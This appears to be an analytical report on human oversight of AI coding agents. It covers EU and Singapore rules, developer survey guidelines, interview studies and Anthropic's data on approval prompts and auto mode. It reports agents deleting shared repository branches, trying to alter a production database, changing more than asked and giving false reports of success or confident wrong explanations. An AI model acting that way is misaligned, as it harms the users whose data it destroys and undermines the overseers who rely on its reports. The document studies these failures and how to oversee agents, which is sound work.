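From an engineer's point of view, it is strange that the law would require a competent overseer for the work assignments but not for a script that could destroy a year's invoices. The Act makes this distinction because it classifies systems by their risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the loss of invoices mainly harms the company. Data protection law still applies to the customers' data in those invoices. The Act's AI literacy rule also applies to ordinary coding agents, but the Omnibus weakened it. Companies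 formerly had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now have to take measures to support its development.

### A high-risk product and the tool that wrote its code

A coding agent can help build a high-risk product without being high-risk itself. If a software firm sells a program that uses AI to rank job applicants, Article 14 requires the firm to design the program so that a recruiter can understand, question and override the rankings. The article does not require a programmer to oversee the agent that wrote the ranking code.

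The firm is still responsible for that code, including any fault the agent introduces, such as one that ranks older applicants lower. Other articles require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documentation and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, whoever or whatever wrote the program. These requirements give the firm a good reason to check agents' work, but let it decide how.

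Later changes to the product may require a more definite check. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An agent that rewrites the ranking method could cause such a modification with one merged pull request. The firm therefore needs someone to decide before release whether a change is substantial, so the law on the product indirectly leads to an approval gate for the agent.

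A coding agent is rarely a safety component, because it is usually not part of the product it helps to write. The Omnibus also narrowed that term. The European Parliament and Council explain that a system does not fulfil a safety function if it is intended solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or performance optimisation. The definition still covers components whose failure endangers people or property. A company that built an agent into a lift's control software and let it change that software while the lift was running might therefore not be exempt.

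### Later dates and unfinished guidance

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, now apply from 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, so companies should not count on another extension if the technical standards are late again.

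The Act also exempts high-risk systems put into service before the relevant date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If the sample company started assigning work items by past performance now, it might avoid the oversight duties well beyond December 2027. But vendors often replace the model behind a coding agent, and that might count as a significant design change.

The Commission's guidance is also late. It was due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the draft appeared in May. The consultation closed on 23 July, and the Commission does not seem to have adopted a final version yet. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only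 the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also cover only whether a system is high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

European standards are meant to give providers technical ways to meet those requirements. The European Parliament and Council cite delays in preparing these standards as one of the reasons for the Omnibus. No finished European standard on human oversight seems to be available yet. A provider that wants to know how many agents one engineer can supervise, or how quickly a stop button has to work, will have to find its own answer.

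### Checkpoints in Singapore's framework

Singapore addresses agents more directly. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. The current version appears to be the 20 May 2026 update, which the law firm Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) still treated as the latest at the end of July. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May update incorporated industry feedback and added best practices and case studies, including on automation bias and third-party agents.

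IMDA recommends that organisations assess and limit the risks before they deploy an agent. They should consider whether the agent can only read data or also change it, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. They should then restrict its autonomy and its access to tools and data to what the task requires. For the billing change, read-only credentials would meet this recommendation.

IMDA also suggests that organisations require a person's approval before an agent takes high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment, and when it behaves unusually. It recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, since approvers get tired and come to trust the agent too much. An audit could reveal that an engineer approved forty scripts in ten minutes, which would look like diligent oversight in a record that only listed the approvals.

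This is much closer to an oversight criterion for coding agents than anything in Article 14. An action triggers it, so it applies to a billing database as readily as to a hospital. But the organisation still has to decide which actions are high-stakes, who approves them and how many bad approvals an audit may find before something has to change. An organisation could define its checkpoints so narrowly that the agent never reaches one.

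The framework helps less with the third task because the harm builds up over many small, reversible assignments, none of which may ever reach a checkpoint. The EU's legislators included this case because they started from the people affected. A company that took both approaches seriously would restrict the agent's access to the billing database and also ask whether past performance is an acceptable basis for assigning work.

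### Whether a duty to oversee can do harm

Nobody can yet judge either instrument by its results. Companies do not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 until December 2027 at the earliest, so there are no enforcement cases. Singapore's framework is less than a year old. Its case studies describe how organisations have applied its recommendations, which is evidence that they are workable, but no published comparison seems to show that they reduce incidents.

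In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight that such policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can also make matters worse, because officials who believe that a person will catch the errors may adopt an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected as too flawed. When it fails, they can blame that person instead of the people who chose the system.

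Green therefore proposed shifting the burden to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and present evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review and reject the plan. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as a promising alternative to the Act's reliance on individual overseers.

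Green wrote about governments, and his argument needs changes before it applies to software. An official who reviews a prediction that someone will commit a crime may have no way to test it, whereas an engineer can run the billing script on a copy of the database and count the invoices. When people can verify the work, oversight is more likely to succeed than it was under the policies he studied. But his warning about legitimacy still applies. A manager may give an agent write access to the live database only because "an engineer approves everything". If the engineer does not have time to read the scripts, the approval rule has made the company less safe. His objection applies almost in full to the work assignments, which nobody can easily verify.

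Others accept that oversight often fails but try to establish when it can work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* gives four conditions that are a useful test of the Act: the overseer needs causal power, access to knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to stop and override the system, which gives them causal power, as does the authority that Article 26 requires. They must also be able to understand the system and interpret its output, which gives them access to knowledge. For self-control, the Act offers little beyond awareness of automation bias and unspecified support. Neither article mentions the overseer's intentions or rules out paying reviewers by the number of changes they approve.

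These conditions answer Green's objection only if somebody checks that a particular overseer meets them. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes the difficulty of choosing between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and empirical tests, which cost more and depend on the context. The Act leaves much of this choice to providers, because those selling systems for managing workers generally assess their own compliance. For coding agents, an empirical test need not be expensive. Before giving the agent write access, the company could give the engineer several conversion scripts, some with a serious fault, and count how many of the faulty ones she rejects.

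## Guidelines written from developers' own accounts

The AI Act leaves most coding agents to the companies that use them, and in practice individual developers often decide what to hand over. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026), mostly from Oregon State University and Microsoft, turned developers' accounts of where they do and do not want AI into 35 guidelines. They cite the expert group's seven requirements as related work, not as the basis for the guidelines.

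### From survey answers to guidelines

The answers come from a survey that Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025) first reported in *AI Where It Matters*. In July 2025 they emailed 8,000 developers at Microsoft and received 1,193 responses, of which 860 were valid. Each participant answered questions on up to three of five kinds of work: development; design and planning; quality and risk; infrastructure and operations; and "meta-work" such as documentation and mentoring. The two open-ended questions covered where AI should play the biggest role, and what it should not handle and why.

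Four researchers coded these answers. They derived 105 guidelines for single tasks and merged them into 35. Twelve developers and five researchers from outside the team then commented on the wording.

The figure of 860 somewhat overstates the evidence. *To Copilot and Beyond* (Choudhuri, Bird et al., 2026), which used the same survey, reports that only 353 of the 816 people who completed the development questions wrote anything substantive. For infrastructure and operations, only 101 of 283 did, so the guidelines on production systems draw on answers from about a hundred people.

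In the guidelines paper, the survey questions open with a phrase about integrating AI "responsibly", which the team's other papers on the survey leave out. The researchers may have shortened the questions in those papers. But if the developers never saw the phrase, they were describing what they would like, which may differ from what they consider responsible.

A year later the team asked different developers to rate the guidelines. Between August and September 2026, 332 of the 4,000 people invited at Microsoft responded (8.3%), including some at its subsidiary GitHub. The team also approached five other companies, but only the drug company Pfizer agreed. Pfizer contributed 74 responses, and its response rate is unknown because managers passed the survey on internally. After excluding people who rated nothing or finished implausibly fast, the team kept 258 participants, 41 of them from Pfizer.

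Participants rated whether each guideline was clearly worded, whether it applied to their work, and whether they wanted to adopt it. Excluding "Unsure", which made up 6% of all ratings, 92% of the ratings were positive for clarity, 91% for relevance and 89% for adoption. The team found no statistically significant difference between the companies, but so few participants came from Pfizer that it could have missed a moderate one.

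### Permissions, prohibitions and general demands

The guidelines take three forms. A use-and-demand guideline pairs a use of AI with a condition, such as using it to explain unfamiliar code while demanding links to the sources. A limit-or-prohibit guideline restricts AI's role or rules it out. Six cross-cutting guidelines set demands for all kinds of work, such as asking for clarification when context is missing.

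Seven of the 35 guidelines help most with allocation decisions. The table shortens their wording. Choudhuri and colleagues did not match the guidelines to the EU requirements, so the matches in the last column are approximate.

| Guideline | Rule | Relevant | Want to adopt | Closest EU requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DV1 | AI may automate routine, verifiable development tasks under human oversight, with a plan and steps people can review | 98% | 97% | Human agency and oversight |
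| DV4 | AI makes changes in reviewable increments and holds consequential ones for human sign-off | 98% | 94% | Human agency and oversight |
| DV6 | AI may not make or finalise security- and performance-critical development decisions | 91% | 84% | Technical robustness and safety |
| DP6 | AI may not make or finalise consequential design and planning decisions, including architecture, business logic and the automatic assignment of tasks | 92% | 84% | Human agency and oversight |
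| QR4 | AI may not certify the correctness or quality of its own output | 91% | 83% | Technical robustness and safety |
| IO4 | AI may not change production environments, critical infrastructure, security configurations or access controls on its own | 91% | 86% | Technical robustness and safety |
| IO5 | AI may not communicate with stakeholders or make emergency decisions autonomously | 81% | 84% | Accountability |

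Developers want the two permissions a little more than the five prohibitions. For most of the prohibitions, several percent of respondents said the rule applied to their work but did not want to adopt it.

The team also asked how developers would apply the guidelines. For DV1, developers described delegating mechanical code changes that they had dictated and could verify. For DV4, they would break a large change into small increments and check each one, though some would let the agent produce a draft pull request before stepping in. One developer wanted approval gates "enforced by actual governance tools (hooks, vs prompts)", since an agent may fail to follow a prompt. A hook is a script that runs automatically at a set point and can block an action. On critical decisions (DV6), developers would discuss the options with AI and then choose for themselves. For DP6, they would have the AI list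 its assumptions and rejected alternatives so that a person could confirm them before work continued.

To comply with QR4, developers suggested tests that give the same result every time and automated builds that expose false reports of success. They also suggested checking that tests written by AI exercise the intended behaviour. Some suggested having a second agent, based on a different model, review the first agent's work. This review satisfies QR4 but not Ronanki's rule about an Accountable human.

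For IO4, developers mentioned firewalls, sandboxes (isolated environments that limit the damage an agent can do) and identity controls. A person would approve or carry out any consequential change. For IO5, they would make a named person accountable for emergency decisions and for messages sent under that person's name, and let agents report only routine release status.

IO4 comes closest to an oversight criterion because it requires a person to act before a change to production, or to the other systems it lists, can proceed. DV4 and DV6 are less definite because each team has to decide what "consequential" and "critical" mean. None of the seven specifies who must approve or what that person has to know. Choudhuri and colleagues deliberately kept the guidelines general and expect teams to confirm or revise them.

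### Why developers draw the line there

The team's earlier papers help explain these rules. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, sorted 1,535 answers from 448 developers by the most autonomy each would accept. They used five levels:

1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer decides and does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
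4. AI decides and acts, and the developer may veto.
5. AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement.

Three language models sorted the answers by fixed rules, and two researchers who checked a sample largely agreed with the sorting. In most answers, developers stopped at an approval gate or before it. They stopped at level 3 or below in 74% of the answers, and accepted level 4 in 10% and level 5 in 16%.

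Developers granted AI less autonomy in design and planning than in development. Their median answer for design and planning was level 2, at which AI only makes suggestions. This fits DP6. They granted more autonomy in quality and risk, which includes testing, perhaps because checking is already part of that work.

How developers felt about a task also mattered, but the effects were small. Those who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work (the odds were about 18% lower for each standard deviation increase in accountability). *AI Where It Matters* had found that accountability was associated with more use of AI. The two findings are compatible, because an engineer who is responsible for a billing database might ask an agent to criticise her script but still write it herself.

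Developers who identified strongly with a task were less likely to let AI decide without their approval, while those who found a task demanding were more likely to do so. This is a problem for approval gates, because the developers who find the work hardest may be the most willing to stop checking it.

All the measured factors, including the kind of work, explained only about 7% of the variation in how much AI autonomy developers accepted. Adding stable differences between individuals raised this to 49%. Two engineers on the same team may therefore accept very different levels of autonomy, and a company that leaves the decision to each of them will get inconsistent oversight.

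In *To Copilot and Beyond*, Choudhuri and colleagues use the term "bounded delegation" to describe how developers hand over the tedious work around their craft but keep the craft itself. One developer wrote of AI in operations that it "does not get any permissions to do anything but read and alert". The researchers argue that this boundary reflects professional identity and is unlikely to move simply because models improve. In the later study of autonomy, however, they expect the next model release may move it again.

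These papers do not independently confirm one another. The study of autonomy apparently uses the same answers as the July 2025 survey, since it reports the same numbers of invitations and responses and most of the same exclusion counts.

### What developers add to the requirements, and what they leave thin

Developers are much more specific than the expert group about what makes work reviewable. CC4 requires AI to back its claims with evidence people can verify, and to state its assumptions, scope and uncertainty. It has the highest ratings of any guideline, at 99% for both relevance and adoption. CC5 requires AI to deliver output in self-contained pieces that a person can review, and 92% want to adopt it. Both guidelines help an overseer understand what the agent has done. For the billing script, the agent would have to show which invoices it had examined instead of claiming that the conversion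 was safe.

DP5 allows AI to create and update work items if every change is easy to review and undo (92% want to adopt it). A reversibility condition would be more useful for production systems. However, IO4's wording treats a change that takes seconds to undo the same as one that destroys data, even though developers in *To Copilot and Beyond* wanted to exclude irreversible actions and those that lose data from automated incident handling.

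The guidelines also treat skill as part of human agency. Under DV5, AI may coach developers if it explains itself clearly, and under MW3 it should make learners practise and think for themselves. The expert group's 2020 list only includes a question about whether a system could de-skill workers.

Fairness receives much less attention. Only DP4 mentions it, in a rule about using AI to inform plans and assign people to work. The 2025 survey offers a possible reason. Developers had to pick the five most important of eight principles for AI tools, and they chose reliability and safety in 85% of cases but fairness in only 32%. They chose fairness more often for design and for work with people. The researchers warn against concluding that any principle is optional, and one participant said he had picked the basics because tools did not yet get those right.

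None of the 35 guidelines covers environmental effects. The Software Sustainability Institute describes a guide to AI-assisted research software that discusses both these effects and licensing. The guidelines also offer little to people outside the development team. They give a customer who loses an invoice no right to an explanation or to redress, which the expert group includes under accountability. Developers want a person to sign off on consequential changes, but they do not settle who bears the consequences if that person is wrong.

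### The three sample tasks under the guidelines

DV1 permits the library upgrade. The agent presents a plan, changes the version number and the lines that call the library, and opens a pull request. QR4 requires the company's build system to run the tests, because the agent's own report that they passed is not enough. Developers would probably welcome this arrangement, since half of those who wrote substantive answers about development wanted help with accumulated maintenance, which includes managing dependencies like this one.

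The guidelines require somebody to approve the upgrade only if the team considers it consequential. The team may not consider it so for a date library, which makes the guidelines more lenient here than Ronanki's matrix. But if the library encrypts passwords, DV6 would leave the decision to a person because the choice is critical to security.

IO4 bars the agent from converting the live billing database on its own. Under DV4, the agent would split the change into steps, such as adding the new columns and copying the amounts, and an engineer could review each one before the next starts. The agent would remove the old column only after she signed off. If the conversion fails at night, IO5 bars the agent from deciding by itself to restore a backup.

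However, "on its own" could mean that an engineer approves the script and lets the agent run it, or that she runs it herself. One developer already had AI write scripts for manual operations on production systems but did not think it should run the commands. Another called a realistic staging environment "crucial" for checking infrastructure changes. None of the guidelines requires a trial on a copy or a recent backup, and the contractor on the night shift could approve the script without having seen the database.

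The guidelines differ most from the matrix on assigning tasks. Ronanki lets an agent assign tasks if a human is Accountable, but DP6 rules this out. Under DP4, the agent may still inform assignments if it does so fairly, considers people's interests and skills, and discloses its assumptions. A team lead could therefore ask the agent for a proposal but would have to assign the tasks herself.

In *To Copilot and Beyond*, 30.5% of those who wrote about design and planning wanted a tool that turns an approved design into work items and a schedule, but they did not want it to assign the items to individuals automatically. This objection deserves some weight because it comes from people who receive such assignments, whom Ronanki's example left out.

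In practice, the difference could be small. If the head of the team accepts the agent's proposal unchanged every Monday, she complies with DP6 and the outcome is the same as under the matrix. DP4 asks for fairness but does not rule out using past performance, so the AI Act would probably still treat the system as high-risk. The developers who might object most to being ranked by speed could base their objection only on the word "fairly".

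### Where developers disagree

The share who want to adopt a guideline is below 70% for only two, MW2 (62%) and MW7 (61%). MW2 lets AI automate routine communication if a person approves consequential messages, and MW7 limits AI's role in mentoring.

These low ratings probably have opposite causes. The reluctant developers whom Choudhuri and colleagues quote on MW2 want less AI than it allows. One explained that "my voice is part of what makes me who I am". MW7 sets a limit on AI, so developers who reject it may want AI to do more mentoring, or may want each mentor to decide. The researchers lean towards the second explanation. They also report that 85% of junior and 76% of senior developers found MW7 relevant, which is hard to reconcile with the overall figure of 64%.

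The ratings leave such questions open, because survey participants were told to agree with a guideline only if they accepted every part of it. A developer who rejected MW2 might dislike automated messages or find the approval a nuisance.

Some developers want AI to decide more than DP6 allows. One had come to think AI could make logistical decisions "much better", which would free him for creative work. Another wanted agents to have their own identities and access to production, with a human still in control. On QR4, one participant doubted that people could keep up with reviewing and wanted good automated evaluations to act as the gate.

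This group's position is reasonable. Ordering fifty small fixes is a planning decision, but an agent may do it well and a person can easily change the order. DP6 leaves some room for this because it covers only "consequential" decisions, yet it lists automatic task assignment as an example without exception. In the study of autonomy, developers with more AI experience were also more willing to let AI decide, so support for DP6 may weaken as more developers gain experience with AI.

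Developers also disagree about CC6, which requires labels on AI-generated contributions. While 95% find it relevant, only 81% want to adopt it. Supporters argue that reviewers check code better if they know where it came from. An opponent feared that labels would give colleagues an excuse: "not my fault, AI wrote that!" A company could avoid this by having the label name both the tool and the person responsible for the code.

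### What a wish to adopt can show

As with the practitioner survey by Ronanki and colleagues, the high ratings show that people find the advice sensible, but not that they follow it. A developer can want agents kept out of production while her own agent still has production credentials someone gave it during an incident. The team asked participants how they would apply the guidelines but did not inspect their repositories, permissions or approval records.

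Respondents could also endorse a guideline without having to weigh its drawbacks. For example, the survey had no question about whether they would still want sign-off if it delayed a release by two days. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond, and that developers may have endorsed guidelines they would not sustain.

The researchers see the high ratings after a year as a sign that the guidelines capture lasting aspects of the work. That is plausible, given how much coding agents improved in the meantime. But the new participants rated rules that others had written. If the team had asked them the original open questions, they might have set different limits.

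Adoption could also be weak. The team proposes turning the guidelines into "skills", files of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for them. A skill could tell the agent to split its changes into increments and stop before a consequential one. A skill like this is easy to try, but a development team could claim to have adopted IO4 because of one sentence in a file, without the hooks or restricted permissions that would enforce it.

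Even if every developer followed the guidelines, someone would still have to show that they prevent harm. Choudhuri and colleagues did not compare teams that use the guidelines with teams that do not, and they leave open whether agents that follow the guidelines improve developers' work. For IO4, a company could start by counting the production changes that went through without the required approval and the approved changes that still caused an incident.

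## How developers oversee coding agents in daily use

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee their agents, whereas the guideline survey measured what developers want. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. Thirteen of the developers had programmed for at least seven years, and 16 used agents at least several times a week. Like the researchers, 12 worked at Microsoft, because developers elsewhere hesitated to discuss confidential work. The interviews therefore show how some heavy users at well-funded companies describe their work, but not how common each practice is.

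### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar and colleagues describe four forms of oversight. They asked what developers did before, during and after a run, so these categories partly reflect their questions.

Before handing over a task, developers set limits, which the researchers call a priori control. One engineering manager kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Others maintained a file of standing instructions in the repository, and some kept the default settings. The main difficulty was that developers still felt they had little control, because an agent might follow its instructions one day and ignore them the next. They also knew little about how the agent worked, and one used an agent that another team had set up. Instruction files also affect when an agent asks a person. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) found more directives that tighten oversight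 than directives that loosen it in the sample they labelled by hand.

Developers also planned the task with the agent (co-planning). They drafted a plan, questioned it, and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. One wrote the core of the code by hand when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the problem. The main difficulty was judging how much detail the agent needed. One developer gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. An agent that takes this literally writes code for exactly that trip, whereas a programmer would add a setting for the length of the break. In the billing task, an engineer might ask for separate amount and currency columns without thinking to mention old invoices that list no currency.

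Few of the developers monitored the agent during a run. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and the others skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. Stepping in was also difficult. One developer found that correcting the agent did not get it back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Another estimated that the agent's explanations were wrong 10% of the time but always sounded confident.

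The researchers suspect that developers rarely watched agents work because they delegated small tasks. On production software, a run typically took between a few dozen seconds and a minute.

The developers talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards. They read the changed lines, ran tests and sometimes had another model judge the result. How strictly they reviewed depended on the project. One read and approved every line of production code, while another let the agent "just run wild" on demonstrations. The main difficulty was that they did not know the code well, because they had not written it. One developer spent a long time working out how to change a font size. The agent might also alter other parts of the code while fixing a fault, so developers felt they had to review everything again after a correction.

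### Four shortcuts in review

The developers used shortcuts to keep up. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations, not laziness, which seems fair because nobody can check everything. But each shortcut relies on an assumption that is sometimes wrong.

Some developers treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. One looked only at the plan and did not care what the agent did in between. This fails when the agent departs from the plan. Suppose the plan for the billing change is to copy the amounts, compare the totals and then remove the old column. If the comparison stops with an error and the agent skips it, the plan still lists the comparison. A log of the commands would show that it was skipped, but only 20% of 203 coding-agent users surveyed in August and September 2026 reported logging or auditing agents' actions (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From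 Delegation to Action Approval*).

Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests, which is a demanding condition. Relying on tests works fairly well for the library upgrade, where people wrote most of the tests long before the agent made its change. It fails when the tests omit the case that matters, or when the agent wrote both the code and the tests from the same misunderstanding. It is also weak for the billing script, because tests usually run on a small invented database and can pass even though the script would lock the real invoice table for twenty minutes.

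Developers also relied on a quick look at the names of new functions, the agent's summary or a diagram they had asked it to draw. These checks can catch an unnecessary function or a file the agent left out, but they miss faults that look ordinary, such as a "less than" that should be "less than or equal to". In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of respondents found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code.

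The fourth shortcut was to trust the agent in areas the developer did not know well. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if they agreed. Developers in this position lack the knowledge to notice when the agent is wrong. Agreement between two agents is some evidence, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake.

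The shortcuts can also fail together. If one agent writes the plan, code, tests and summary, a single misunderstanding could cause errors in all four. An engineer who checks them all may wrongly treat them as independent evidence.

### What the picture of a watching person leaves out

Most of this oversight takes place before or after the run, so it fits poorly with the expert group's three forms, in which a person can intervene in every decision cycle (human-in-the-loop), monitor operation (human-on-the-loop), or decide whether and how to use the system (human-in-command). Setting limits comes close to human-in-command because the developer decides how to use the agent. Joint planning and review are harder to classify because the answer depends on what counts as a "decision cycle". A developer who approves the plan and later the code is in the loop if the cycle is a whole work item, but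 hardly any of the 17 developers were in the loop if it is a single command.

If a company checks whether its agents are under control by looking only for stop buttons and live monitoring screens, it will overlook the hour an engineer spent on the plan. It may also buy a monitoring tool for runs that finish within a minute.

Practice may have changed since the interviews. In a survey by Wu and colleagues a year later, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. The sample was not representative, and "watching" may have meant only occasional glances, which Dhanorkar and colleagues counted as barely monitoring.

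Longer runs could be another reason. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures the length of "turns" in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took around 45 seconds, much like the short runs in the interviews. But the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so reviewing only the result of these rare runs may be too late.

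### Approval prompts in Claude Code

Approval prompts are the most literal form of human-in-the-loop oversight. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it shows the request and waits for a person to accept or reject it. Claude Code used to do this by default.

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period, so the difference may not be a trend. Anthropic also measured its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption.

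The 97% approval rate covers only actions that required a person's approval. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and many users had also set rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. Developers who found the prompts pointless may therefore be missing from the data behind this rate.

In Anthropic's February study of interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, oversight habits differed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

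Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents, but have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, and it fits the 57% who told Wu and colleagues that they watch and intervene. But anyone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months is a heavy user, and may have worked differently from the start. Interruptions are also a rough measure of oversight. When Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 of them by reason, users were supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

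### What a 97% approval rate can mean

A high approval rate does not by itself show inattention. If an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are harmful, a careful engineer who rejects exactly those 30 approves 97%. A careless engineer who rejects 30 at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the harmful requests. An evaluator has to know which requests were harmful to tell the two engineers apart.

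Most requests are probably harmless. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, the company's own model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. The actions came from many customers' products, not Claude Code, but the result suggests that even a very attentive person would have little to reject.

Some evidence also suggests that people choose where to pay attention. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 76.6% said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges. However, 33.6% said they skimmed requests, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become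 less careful over time. Only 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, and people tend to overrate their own care when asked such questions.

Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. A company therefore can't assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also reads permission requests closely.

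Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained when the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may hear of more incidents and also approve more actions without close review. The finding gives reason to doubt that warnings alone will make overseers careful.

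The design of the prompts is part of the problem. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products on the market show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of changed lines give people more to judge. This may partly explain why users reject so many more plans, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. In the billing task, a request to run the conversion script looks the same whether or not the script removes the old column, so an engineer can't tell from the prompt whether she is approving the removal.

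*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. These counts don't measure how often prompts fail in general, but they suggest that paying more attention would not have helped every user.

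The most direct test is to plant a request that people should reject. For an Anthropic coding study, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts, as expected from approval fatigue.

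This is strong evidence that the testers were inattentive, but they had less reason to be careful than an engineer at work, because a destructive command in their artificial environment could not damage a project they cared about. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless commands.

The high approval rate probably reflects both harmless requests and inattention, in unknown proportions. Anthropic may already have data that would help separate the two. It could take a random sample of approved requests, have independent engineers judge which ones deserved rejection, and publish the approval rate for each level of risk. If users rejected 1% of the harmless requests but half of the dangerous ones, they would be choosing well. Response times would also help, since nobody can assess a long command in half a second. A company could collect the same data on its own engineers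 and count how often they undo something they approved.

### Handing the approval to a model

Anthropic introduced auto mode in Claude Code because people either approved nearly every permission prompt or switched the prompts off. In this mode, a second model checks actions that could do damage and blocks those it considers destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The mode is meant to prevent incidents like those in Anthropic's internal log, where one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared repository, and another tried to change the structure of a production database.

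In August 2026, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while enterprise customers have to opt in for now. For teams that don't change their settings, the vendor's decision shifted approval of most actions from engineers to a model, though someone on the team is still accountable for the results.

Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the test with paid testers. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. In most of those misses, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. These results are good, but 52 is a small sample, and clearly dangerous commands are easier to recognise than a plausible script with a fault in it.

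Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded the sessions and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm was defined as at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. However, users chose their own mode, and those working on live databases may well have kept manual approval because serious harm was easier to cause there. The comparison also excludes all sessions that the safety system did not flag.

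Anthropic's February study argues that policymakers should ask whether people can monitor the agent and step in, rather than require them to approve every action, which creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The evidence on approval fatigue supports this for routine work such as the library upgrade, where an engineer gains little from approving each command and can review the pull request at the end.

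Approval fatigue is a poor argument against a few well-chosen approval gates, which come up too rarely to cause much of it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, even in auto mode. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, so developers might also welcome such gates.

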